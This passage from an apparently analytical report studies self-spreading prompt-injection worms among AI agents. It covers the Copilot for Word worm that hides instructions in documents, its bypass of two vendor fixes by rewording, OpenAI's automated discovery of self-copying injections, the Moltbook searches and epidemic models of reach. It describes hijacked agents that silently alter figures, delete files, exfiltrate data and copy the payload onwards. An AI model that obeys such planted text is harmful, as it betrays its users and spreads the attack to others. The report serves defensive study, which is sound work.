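Zha and Wang also argue more generally that reading can be more dangerous than writing. Access controls usually treat reading as a threat to secrecy and writing as the main threat to a system's integrity, because someone who can write to a file can corrupt it. But an agent decides what to do next based on what it has read, so reading a hostile file can change how it uses all its other permissions.

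Suppose a company lets an agent send email and read every document in a shared folder, but not change any of them. If someone plants a document in the folder, the agent may read it and email the company's files to a stranger. A reviewer worried about damage to the folder would consider these permissions safe because the agent can't write to it.

The claim is mainly an argument about how agents work, and the attacks illustrate it without comparing the harm from reads and writes. A worm needs both, because someone has to write the text before an agent can read it, and an agent that can read but cannot write or send anything might be misled but could not infect another. The useful part of the claim is that engineers should not ignore read-only connections. These connections can infect an agent, even though they might look like the safest kind on a service dependency graph.

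### A Word document that infects the next one

Many office workers use an AI assistant to draft documents based on earlier ones. On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published a worm that spreads this way through Microsoft's Copilot for Word. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes the demonstration. The attacker puts instructions in a document that Copilot can read but a human reader does not see. When someone uses that document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions.

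In Måløy's test, Copilot followed the payload's instructions to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report, copy the hidden text into the report and conceal it there. It did this without telling the user. The document is therefore the carrier. Copilot copies the payload from a source document into a new one, which may later become someone else's source.

The user doesn't always have to choose the infected file. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Copilot could also find it while searching the victim's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. This resembles Maria's assistant searching her mailbox for related emails. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) gives the example of an infected market analysis from the internet, which could alter a company's financial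 report. That report could then infect others.

Måløy also found that the chain continued after the original file was gone, because the new document contained its own copy of the text. This is good evidence that the worm can spread from document to document. But the press reports do not describe a test in which it passed between the accounts of different people or companies, and they give no success rate. In a summary that Willison (2026) quotes, Måløy writes that the instructions "can trigger again" when someone uses the infected document in another task with Copilot. The worm therefore spreads only when a person uses an infected document to draft or edit something with Copilot.

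Human review helps less here than with Morris II, whose infected replies would have looked odd to anyone who read them. A person who checks the Word document sees an ordinary report. They might notice wrong figures, especially if they know the business, but would not see the text that spreads the infection. If an attacker used a payload with less obvious effects, or none at all, the user would have little reason to be suspicious.

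Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, said he had often seen hidden text before, but never any designed to copy itself. Måløy calls the worm one of the first public demonstrations of such an attack during ordinary document work in a mainstream office suite. That more limited claim is fair, since Morris II ran on a purpose-built email client.

### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. In early April, Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature that blocked his original text. He bypassed the block with reworded text the same week, so Microsoft opened a second case. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had bypassed that fix too, this time using GPT-5.6, the newest model available.

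He then offered Microsoft another two weeks. When he published, 144 days after his first report and well past the customary 90, he could still reproduce the attack. He withheld its exact wording. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Microsoft said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher", and described safeguards at several points. Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix, and the coverage does not report that one followed.

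Microsoft's statement and Måløy's result are compatible if "findings" means the specific texts he submitted. Blocking those texts does not stop a new one that does the same thing. The evidence is limited, because we can't infer from one skilled person breaking a fix how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, and the second fix may have made the attack harder without stopping it. But both fixes let material keep flowing from old documents into new ones. People use Copilot for Word for this purpose, so Microsoft could not block the flow without removing the feature.

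Måløy had found two other weaknesses in Copilot earlier in the year, according to iTnews. In one, a web page could make Copilot save a false memory that lasted across sessions until someone deleted it. In the other, hidden instructions in an email could change the meeting times in a daily summary or insert internal material into a reply to the attacker. Neither attack copied itself, but they show that text can also enter and leave Copilot through web pages, saved memories and emails, so a data-flow graph that contained only Word documents would be incomplete. Microsoft fixed the memory problem for all customers, but its protection against the email attack works only if a company has turned on a particular setting in its mail system.

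### Self-copying text from an automated attacker

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had produced prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) adds that the discovery came while OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 to resist attacks.

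CBINEWS explains that OpenAI gave GPT-Red the goal of writing self-copying injections. Each injection had to make the target model carry out a harmful task and also repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. The result therefore shows that an automated search can find such injections when someone sets that goal, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker program with a different goal would start making worms.

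The published examples use different carriers:

| Carrier | What the agent did for the attacker | Where it copied the text |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Wrote its reply in the wrong language | Its reply |
| Dataset for a spreadsheet task | Deleted a folder of reports | A file |
| Slack messages | Sent messages to people the attacker had chosen | A further Slack message |

In the email example, a user asked an assistant to answer a message and arrange a training session, and the assistant's reply contained the whole attack. In the Slack example, the first text led the agent through a series of messages that seemed relevant, each of which moved it further from the user's task. The first text itself contained no harmful request. Cross also describes an agent that removed a security check from a program's build script.

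The targets in the email and file examples were internal research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The target in the Slack example was GPT-5.5, the model that Microsoft put into Copilot for Word in July. All the tools were simulated, so the attacks affected no real emails or files. OpenAI reports no sign of such an attack in a real incident.

OpenAI did not show a chain either. In its examples, one agent copies the text to a place where another agent could read it, and the examples end there. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, therefore describes only what the next agent would receive. A second agent might refuse, or the user might give it a task that never brings the text into its input. The evidence covers only the first half of a hop, whereas in 2024 Cohen and colleagues had already tested text that one model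 after another copied. OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of attack is new, but the automatic search is more novel than the self-copying text.

Code comments were another carrier in OpenAI's tests. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated AgentHopper, which spread through code repositories. A repository suits a worm because programmers share it. One programmer's agent can write to it, and another's can read the change after a routine update, even though each agent would keep working if the other stopped.

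In an earlier case, the security company Radware found that an instruction hidden in an email could take over ChatGPT when a user had connected it to a mailbox and asked it to read the mail. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists four possible uses of the attack, including stealing data, planting a lasting memory and spreading onwards through the inbox, but does not describe a second infected mailbox. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, though Radware did not explain how.

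### Human action, observed hops and dependencies

The tests differ in how much a person has to do and in how much of the spread the researchers observed.

| Case | What a person does at each hop | Did the researchers observe a hop? | Does one agent need the other in order to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw worm in *AgentWorm* | Nothing after the first message | Yes, up to five in a row | No, but skills come from a shared marketplace |
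| Scheduled files in Zha and Wang | Nothing after the first text | Yes, three in a row across frameworks | No, they share a message channel |
| Copilot for Word | Drafts or edits with Copilot | Yes between documents, inferred between people | No, but both people use Microsoft's service |
| GPT-Red's examples | Gives the agent a task that leads it to the text | No, one agent copied the text | No |
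| ZombieAgent | Asks ChatGPT to read the mail | None reported | No |

The full chains all come from open-source frameworks, which researchers can install on a closed network with as many agents as they like before letting a worm run. Testing a commercial assistant the same way would mean releasing the worm on the vendor's servers, perhaps among real customers. The thinner evidence about Copilot and ChatGPT may therefore reflect what outsiders can safely test, and it doesn't show that those products are safer.

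A worm that needs a person at every hop will usually spread more slowly, but it does not have to die out. For a Word worm, the reproduction number depends partly on how often people reuse the infected document. If Copilot copies the worm's text half the time and one colleague bases a new report on the document, it produces 0.5 new carriers on average, and the outbreak will probably fade. If six colleagues do so, it produces three. A company's standard template would therefore spread the worm far better than a letter that one person files away, even if the outbreak took months because people used the template only once a quarter.

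The table's last column supports the earlier argument against dependency-based estimates, but both are based on reasoning about how the software works rather than on a measured comparison.

Two people who use Copilot both depend on Microsoft, but that dependency doesn't show the worm's route, just as the shared model service M didn't in the example with three assistants. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million, but an infected report in one finance department can reach only the people who receive it or whose Copilot can find it. The shared service does help with repairs, because Microsoft could change the model for its customers without first finding the infected documents.

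Skills come closest to being an exception. Under the definition of a critical dependency, an agent that has already installed a skill does not depend on ClawHub, because it keeps working if the marketplace goes offline. The engineer would remove that arrow, so the estimate for ClawHub would omit the agent even though the marketplace had supplied the worm. But programmers also use "dependency" for a package that their software includes, and many companies keep lists of these packages. Such a list would show which agents had installed the infected skill, because it records where an agent's content came from. That makes it a partial data-flow graph, but it would not show the agents that received the same worm through a link or a chat message.

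## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Researchers have passed worms between agents on several kinds of software, but as of early October 2026, no public incident report appears to describe a prompt injection worm spreading among real users. OpenAI, which trained a system to write self-copying injections, has seen no sign of them outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS. The Copilot for Word worm that Joos reported was a researcher's demonstration. The best record of real attempts comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because its posts are public and researchers have archived them.

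### The search for worms on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. For *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues analysed a public collection of its posts up to 18 March. They narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They removed every post that mentioned mbc-20, a token at the centre of a long spam campaign. This cut the collection from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million.
2. They searched for typical phrases, such as requests to repost a text or change an agent's identity file. About 35,000 posts matched.
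3. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge which of these posts tried to spread something like a mind virus. About 2,000 posts by about 400 authors remained.
4. They looked for related posts that shared links, unusual names or short passages with these, or had a similar overall meaning.

The 2,000 figure is a count of posts, and each author wrote five on average, so the number of separate attacks was probably much smaller. In each of the clusters from the last step that initially looked like outbreaks, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts.

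The clearest case was a text with instructions for agents to post in a particular forum, remember the request and add the whole text to everything they posted afterwards. This was an attempted worm with advertising as its payload. Seven accounts posted it at regular, matching intervals, probably on behalf of one person. Some other agents followed the instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the text spread by at most one hop.

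The timing shows that the text could not keep itself going, but it doesn't rule out a second hop. While the seven accounts were active, an agent could have picked up the text from one of them or from another agent that had copied it. Suppose each infected agent infected 0.5 others on average. For every agent that the seven accounts infected, later hops would add

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1

more. Half of the infected agents would then have caught the worm at a second or later hop, yet it would still have died out soon after the seven accounts stopped. The safer conclusion is that its reproduction number was below 1.

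Papadopoulos and colleagues found one partial exception, an invented religion called Crustafarianism. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting about it briefly after that agent slowed down. The posts encouraged agents to install a package that overwrote their identity and memory files. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the installation instruction. The religion was also popular with people online, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners were interested.

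### What the search could have missed

Papadopoulos and colleagues call their analysis a "light study". Its largest gap is that the collection contained posts but not the comments below them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted 6.7 million comments and 1.3 million posts up to 9 March, about five comments for every post. A worm that spread through comments could have left little trace in the posts.

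Some evidence suggests that long chains of replies are rare. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied Moltbook's first nine days and found that 88.8% of comments responded directly to a post and only 0.09% were two or more levels below those. But an agent could also read an infected comment under one post and copy it under another, which reply levels would not reveal.

The search phrases limited the results to texts with fairly explicit language about spreading. Agents in the virus chain experiments often reworded messages, and a real worm could change in the same way. Comparing texts by meaning might find reworded copies, but only if at least one version contained one of the phrases.

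Removing the token spam removed half of the posts. Zhang and colleagues describe one operation that posted an identical text for creating a token called CLAW 2,411 times under 136 names, which looks like ordinary spam from one owner. But the filter would also have removed a worm that mentioned mbc-20. The search also could not follow a text that an agent carried to another site, and the Crustafarianism posts included requests for agents to do this.

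Archives of Moltbook can be incomplete too. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate collection whose software could fetch about 36,000 posts a day. That was usually enough, but on 9 February agents wrote about 371,000 posts, and the software captured fewer than 10% of them. A fast-spreading worm could cause a similar surge, so an archive like this could miss most of the posts written during an outbreak.

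These gaps could hide a small outbreak more easily than a large one. A worm that infected thousands of agents through posts would have left many copies from unrelated accounts, and some would probably have contained an obvious phrase. The search is therefore good evidence that no large worm of this type spread on Moltbook before mid-March, but weaker evidence against short chains or spread through comments.

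### Estimates of injected text

Other measurements confirm that agents on Moltbook often saw hostile text, although the estimates depend heavily on what researchers counted. Gautam and colleagues checked 2.6 million posts, written up to 14 April, against 11 text patterns typical of prompt injection. They flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35%, by 1,746 agents. Some of the patterns also occur in harmless programming instructions, and a post quoting an injection to warn others could also match. The search might also have missed reworded attacks.

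Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version of the same archive and included comments. They classed 3.7% of the 15,915 attacks they detected as prompt injection. That is about 590 items, or 0.12% of all posts and comments. Even this may be too high, because one of their examples is a post that explained a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it. That attack targets the website and doesn't depend on an agent mistaking data for instructions.

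Studies that use wider definitions report much larger figures. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classifies 12.8% of about 371,000 early posts as containing adversarial content, and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained instructions that could lead another agent to act. The second figure can include posts in which one agent tells another how to install a useful tool. Neither figure is a rate of prompt injection, and none of the four figures measures how many agents obeyed.

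Replies to attack posts are only a rough measure of how many agents followed the posts' instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.9% of these replies were compliant and 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings. But an agent can agree with a post and do nothing, or follow it without replying. About 13.7% of all agents also showed signs of sharing an owner with other agents, so some of the compliant replies may have come from an attacker's own accounts.

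### Real injections and real worms

Outside Moltbook, attackers have planted many injections that don't copy themselves. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint scanned public web pages and found hidden instructions intended to steal keys, delete files and send payments, along with pranks and harmless requests. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

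These injections are meant to take over any agent that reads the page, which meets the first part of the definition of a worm, but they don't meet the second part because they contain no instruction to copy the text for other agents. Google's scan also excluded social media, where agents are most likely to write for other agents.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case from October 2026. The company Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder that told coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. The researchers reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and they say they stopped the original before it did meaningful damage. This was a real prompt injection, but the article mentions no instruction to pass the file on.

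Other attacks did spread by themselves but relied on ordinary code. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, that spread through software packages in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 packages and two devices belonging to OpenAI employees. The second put back doors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

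Both waves used configuration files for coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which gave the malware more chances to run again. This step would be a prompt injection if an assistant's model read instructions in such a file and followed them, but not if the assistant's software ran a command from the file. Either way, the worms don't count as prompt injection worms, because SC Media describes them as malware, and a program that copies itself doesn't need a model to obey and repeat a text. They do show that attackers already use the files that coding agents load at startup.

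Agents can also spread activity among themselves without an attacker's text. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI test agents shared messages through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined activity involving the company Hugging Face. It does not report any injected text passing from agent to agent.

### Why there has been no known outbreak

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited risk, for three reasons. An attacker may have to test many versions of a text and still find that it fails on another model. Copying is useful only when the attacker cannot reach the target directly, and on Moltbook anyone can. Developers' work to make models refuse harmful requests also makes harmful worms harder to write.

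The argument from cost has weakened since its publication in August, because OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red could find self-copying injections automatically. CBINEWS reports that the attacker behind the email and file injections and its target were both based on the small GPT-5.4-mini. Those two results don't show that a model that small could do the same against a stronger assistant.

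In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, a blog post of 18 August 2026, Miessler suggests a different explanation, which is that attackers may already be collecting email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts that agents could read, but are waiting until most people have connected an agent to them. He expects openly available models to be strong enough by late 2026 or early 2027 to help write injections that work on many assistants. In his scenario, a worm would export each victim's data and send itself to the victim's contacts.

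Miessler offers this as a scenario and gives no evidence that anyone is holding back such an attack. Waiting is also risky, because a new model or filter can block a prepared text. But when Microsoft blocked Måløy's first text for Copilot, he found a replacement within a week, so a skilled attacker might accept that risk.

The attacker in this scenario has a long list of addresses, so sending the injection to everyone on it would be simpler than using a worm. A worm's advantage is that it could also reach contacts who are not on the list, with messages that come from people they know. That advantage would matter most inside companies, where Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect worms to be most useful.

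Both explanations fit the absence of an outbreak so far, but they imply different outcomes as more people use agents. In the formula *R* = *p* × *c*, the first explanation is mainly about *p*, the chance of infection per meeting, while Miessler's is mainly about *c*, the number of clean agents an infected agent meets.

Suppose an infected assistant writes to 50 people before someone cleans it, and each recipient who has an assistant becomes infected with probability *p* = 5%. If 20% of the recipients have an assistant, *R* is 0.5 and the outbreak fades. If 80% have one, *R* is 2 and the outbreak grows, even though the worm is no better at infecting an assistant. If *p* is 1%, *R* is at most 0.5, even if every recipient has an assistant.

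Moltbook offers a partial test, because every account there is meant to be an agent. Near-universal adoption did not lead to a lasting outbreak, which supports the first explanation. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents trusted social media posts less than direct messages, so *p* may be higher in email. A better test would repeat the Morris II experiment with current commercial assistants, large mailboxes and normal user review. If *p* were still tiny in that test, wider adoption would do little to help an attacker.

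Signs of preparation would support Miessler. Forcepoint found the same injection on many websites. It appeared to be a test, possibly to find which AI systems were vulnerable before a more serious attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a Moltbook post with a hidden request for agents to reply with a particular word, which would reveal which agents obeyed. Researchers or pranksters could have planted either one, so they are weak evidence of a planned worm. A stored list of responsive agents, found together with working self-copying texts, would be much stronger evidence.

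### What the lack of reports shows

The lack of reports is strong evidence that no large, destructive worm has spread, but weak evidence that no small, quiet one has, because people are less likely to notice a quiet one. Miessler expects that if an attacker released all the stolen data at once, people would quickly notice and start changing their passwords, whereas an attacker who quietly used a few passwords could continue for much longer.

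If each small outbreak has a 10% chance of being discovered and reported, the chance that three all go unreported is 0.9³, or about 73%. If each has a 90% chance of being discovered and reported, the chance that all three go unreported is 0.1%.

Discovery is especially unlikely if a company doesn't record what its agents read. Investigators might find that an agent had sent a file to a stranger, but without a record of its input they could mistake an injection for a model error or a stolen password. To recognise a worm, they would also have to find the same instruction, or a reworded version, in what a second agent read. The two agents may belong to different companies, and each company might record a single unexplained incident.

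## Estimating reach from data flows

Forecasting how far a worm could spread requires a map of how text flows between components and an estimate of how often the worm's text gets through each connection. The map alone gives an upper limit on the spread. Most of the probabilities are hard to measure, and errors in them can change the forecast from an outbreak that fades to one that grows.

### From a list of stores to a forecast

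An engineer can replace the dependency estimate in five steps:

1. List every store and channel that each agent reads, including mail, shared documents, chat, web pages, memory and any files that load at startup.
2. Note who can write to each one.
3. Note where the agent's own output goes and which other agents can read it there.
4. Start from the agent that the worm takes over and follow the arrows forwards, in order of time, to find everything the worm can reach.
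5. Give each arrow a transmission probability, which is the chance that text reaching an agent along it infects the agent and travels onwards.

For assistants A, B and C from the earlier example, the list might begin like this:

| Store | Who can write to it | Which assistant reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's mail store | Anyone who emails B's user, including A | B | When a search finds the message |
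| Shared document *D* | B and its user | C | When C's user sets a task that involves *D* |
| B's startup file, if it has one | B and its user | B | At the start of every session |

The last column helps in estimating the probabilities, because an agent is more likely to act on a file that loads every session than on one it has to find.

Suppose an infected assistant A has a 20% chance of infecting assistant B, and an infected B has a 10% chance of infecting C. A worm in A reaches C with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it infects 0.22 other assistants on average, whereas a plain reachability count is two. The gap grows with distance, since at 20% per hop a worm completes five hops only about once in 3,000 attempts.

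Extra routes and repeated messages work in the opposite direction. If text has several independent chances to infect an agent, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If each of 20 messages has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A worm that stays in place for a long time can therefore come much closer to the upper limit than a single attempt would suggest. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops.

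### Why the probabilities are hard to know

For email, the chance of a hop is the product of the chances of several steps. The search has to retrieve the infected message, the model has to copy the text, the user has to send the draft, and the recipient has to have an assistant that stores the email. A company can measure retrieval and copying in a test mailbox, but it usually can't see what software the recipient uses.

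The probability also depends on how the text presents its request. Wu and colleagues gave models 20 tasks in which they could take a prohibited action. Across four model set-ups, the models did so in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers put unfinished harmful work into the model's context and told it to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they requested the same harm directly. Testing only direct requests would therefore have underestimated the risk. However, the models received the harmful work as if it were their own earlier steps, so they might comply less often with a message from another agent.

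Even the arrangement of a team can change the estimate. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in teams of agents and recorded how many adopted it over several rounds. They then fitted a model with two parameters: *β*, the chance that an agent holding the claim convinces a given reader in one round, and *δ*, the chance that an agent drops it.

| Layout of the team | *β* | *δ* | Share of agents holding the claim at the end |
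|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The decentralised team had by far the lowest *β*, yet the claim reached nearly all its agents, probably because each heard it from many others. A transmission probability from one system therefore can't be assumed to apply to another. Xie and colleagues also studied false claims rather than worms, and they fitted *β* to the whole adoption curve instead of measuring transmission for each message. Their model treats every attempt as independent, although an agent that has rejected a claim once may well reject it again.

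Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a small error to grow:

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the message graph, a measure of how strongly messages can feed back through it. If every agent reads *k* others, *ρ* equals *k*. In a chain that runs in only one direction, *ρ* is zero, so the condition predicts no growth, even though a worm that always succeeds would infect every agent in the chain once. Such a threshold can therefore help an engineer judge whether an outbreak can sustain itself, but working out which agents it can reach requires the data-flow graph.

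Low probabilities are particularly hard to measure. If a company sends 100 test messages and none infects an assistant, the true infection rate could still be about 3%, because a worm with that rate would fail all 100 times in about 5% of such tests. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% with the same confidence would take about 1,500 messages with no infections.

### The reproduction number for an email worm

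For a worm like Morris II, an engineer can estimate the reproduction number, *R*, from four quantities:

- *m*, the number of emails the assistant drafts each day, all to different people
- *s*, the combined success rate, or the chance that a draft contains a working copy of the worm
- *a*, the share of recipients who have a susceptible assistant
- *d*, the number of days before someone cleans the mailbox

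Each day, *m* × *s* infected emails go out, and *m* × *s* × *a* of them reach a susceptible assistant. Over the whole infection,

*R* = *m* × *s* × *a* × *d*.

Suppose Maria's assistant drafts 10 emails a day, 10% of the recipients have a susceptible assistant, and she sends every draft unedited. With *s* = 0.20, the rate Cohen and colleagues measured with 101-email mailboxes, her mailbox causes 10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.2 new infections a day, so *R* reaches 1 on the fifth day and exceeds it after that.

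A second illustration uses *s* = 0.002 to show how poor retrieval from a large mailbox could affect *R*. This is roughly the rate if the assistant retrieved 20 of 10,000 emails at random and the model always followed the worm's instructions. At this rate, *R* takes 500 days to reach 1.

| Combined success rate | Share of recipients with a susceptible assistant | New infections per day | Days until *R* reaches 1 |
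|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 10% | 0.002 | 500 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.01 | 100 |

These rows show that a hundredfold uncertainty about retrieval makes it equally uncertain how quickly someone has to clean the mailbox, though none of them is a measurement of a real outbreak. If Maria reads her drafts and lets only one in ten infected drafts through, the five days become 50.

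Over 500 days, the assumption about different people also stops being realistic, because Maria would have to write to 5,000 of them. Suppose instead that she has 200 regular correspondents, writes to them equally often, and sends each of them *k* emails before someone cleans her mailbox. Then

*R* = 200 × *a* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ].

With 20 susceptible correspondents, *R* cannot exceed 20, however long the infection lasts. At the low success rate, repeated emails hardly matter, and *R* after 500 days is still about 0.98. They matter more at the high rate, where after 100 days the simple formula gives 20 and the corrected one gives 13.4.

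Mailing lists have the opposite effect. Zou, Towsley and Gong examined more than 800,000 Yahoo groups in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email* and found sizes from 4 members to over 100,000. If Maria's assistant replies to a list on which 100 people have a susceptible assistant, one email can cause 100 infections. At a success rate of 0.20, that email causes 20 infections on average but infects nobody in four cases out of five, so an average can hide a small chance of a very large jump.

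### Agents that meet at random

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to model an outbreak among agents. It simulated up to one million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. In each round, the simulation paired agents at random. One agent in each pair asked a question and sent a picture from its album, and the other answered and saved the picture. The attack spread through one picture, which the researchers had altered so that agents tended to choose it from their albums and to produce a harmful sentence when they saw it.

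Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture, *β* the chance that a carrier asking a question infects its partner, and *γ* the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. The share changes over time according to

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

The first term counts new infections, which occur only when a carrier is paired with a clean agent. It is divided by 2 because only the agent asking the question can pass the picture on. The second term counts recoveries. When *c* is small, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so the share grows only if *β*/2 is greater than *γ*.

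Gu and colleagues show that the infection dies out if *β* ≤ 2*γ*, and that otherwise the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. A carrier infects about *β*/2 others per round at first and stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds on average. Its reproduction number *R* is therefore *β*/(2*γ*), and the infection dies out when *R* is 1 or less. For example, with *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, *R* is 4 and three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the picture.

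In the largest simulation, the picture infected almost every agent within 27 to 31 rounds. The researchers had placed it in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. By their equation, starting from one album would have added about 14 rounds, even with perfect transmission and no recovery. Going from a million agents to a billion would add about another 14, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population.

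The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it provides little evidence about worms made of text. In a comparison with 256 agents, Gu and colleagues also tried a text request to spread harmful content, which infected none of them. The simulated agents talked constantly to strangers, whereas an email assistant writes mostly to people its user already knows.

An agent recovered only when newer pictures pushed the harmful one out of its album. In one test, cutting the album from ten pictures to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78% to 54%, but the share still passed 90% about seven rounds later. A mailbox may keep messages for years, so an infected assistant could take far longer to recover by itself. New mail would instead make each search less likely to find the worm, which lowers *β*.

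*AgentWorm* applies a similar equation to text. It multiplies five contacts per cycle by the measured success rate (40% for the most resistant model and 84% for the least) to get reproduction numbers of 2.00 and 4.20. These numbers count only the new infections an infected agent causes in a single cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an agent causes between 21 and 32 new infections over its whole infection. The paper's formula also implies that cleaning half of the infected agents each cycle would still leave 37% of agents infected with the most resistant model and 58% with the least.

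The projection depends on the assumption of five contacts. With one contact every ten cycles and 5% cleaning, the same formula gives a reproduction number of about 0.8 for the most resistant model, so the outbreak fades.

A real outbreak starts with one or a few agents, so it can die out by chance even when its reproduction number is above 1. *AgentWorm* also states that any reproduction number above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but this is true only of the equation, which follows averages. Zou and colleagues note that if an email worm sends *n* copies and each recipient opens one with probability *p*, it infects nobody with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Maria's case, an infection that lasts ten days sends out 100 emails, each with a 2% chance of infecting someone, so *R* is 2. About 13% of these mailboxes would infect no one, and about one outbreak in five would die out at some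 point.

### Who writes to whom

Real correspondence is far from random. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, reconstructed a network from the address books on a university computer system. It contained 16,881 active users, with an arrow from each user to everyone in their address book. Only about a quarter of users had an address book, and users, including those without one, had an average of 3.38 arrows each.

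The researchers then assumed the worst case, in which the virus infects everyone in every address book it reaches. Even so, a large outbreak infected at most 9,132 users, or 54% of the network. In a population that mixes at random, a virus that never fails and never gets cleaned eventually infects everyone, but many users here were in nobody's address book or belonged to small separate groups. Only 23% of the arrows had a matching arrow in the other direction, so a route from one person to another often did not lead back.

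However, the average of 3.38 understates how easily a virus could spread among the users it reached. People with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's, so a virus following the arrows tends to reach users who can pass it to many others. The paper's figures imply that a user at the end of a randomly chosen arrow had about 16 contacts. If those contacts overlapped little, an outbreak could keep growing with a transmission probability of about 6%, rather than the 30% suggested by the average of 3.38.

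For Morris II, which travels in ordinary correspondence, records of sent mail show potential reach better than address books do. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues calculated in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that preventing an epidemic would require protecting about 10% of users in the address-book network, starting with the best connected, but about 87% in a network of four months of email traffic from a large corporate department. The traffic network evidently had many alternative routes, so a text worm that uses it would not depend on a few well-connected people. Stopping a worm that often fails to infect would probably require protecting fewer users than these figures suggest.

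*Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* describes email traffic as scale-free, meaning that the share of people with a given number of contacts falls slowly enough as that number grows that a few people have very many. In an ideal scale-free network, the infection rate needed for an outbreak can be close to zero. But Balthrop and colleagues found that neither of their email networks was scale-free. A company should therefore estimate the threshold from its own mail records instead of assuming that it is practically zero.

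Colleagues also tend to write to each other, which slows a worm down. Zou et al. illustrate this with a grid in which everyone has four neighbours. One infected person infects three neighbours, so four people are infected. An equation that assumes the infected are scattered at random counts four links for each of them, or 16 in total, along which the infection can spread. But three links join infected people to each other and are counted from both ends, so only 10 lead to someone clean, and the equation overestimates the speed by 60%. A refined version, which leaves out the link through which each person caught the infection, still overestimates it by 20%.

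The researchers confirmed the bias in simulations of 100,000 users with an average of eight contacts each, using three kinds of network. In 100 further runs of an email worm under identical conditions, the spread varied greatly between runs until about 5% of users were infected. A company would hope to stop a worm long before that point, so even a correct average would be a poor guide to what happens in the first few days.

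### Shared models and attackers who adapt

All these equations use average probabilities, which can hide differences between companies. Suppose an infected assistant contacts four others before someone cleans it. Half of all assistants run a model that the text infects 40% of the time, and the rest run one that it never infects. The average probability is 20%, so *R* appears to be 0.8. But companies usually buy the same assistant for all their staff, so *R* is zero inside some companies and 1.6 inside those with the vulnerable model, where the worm can spread.

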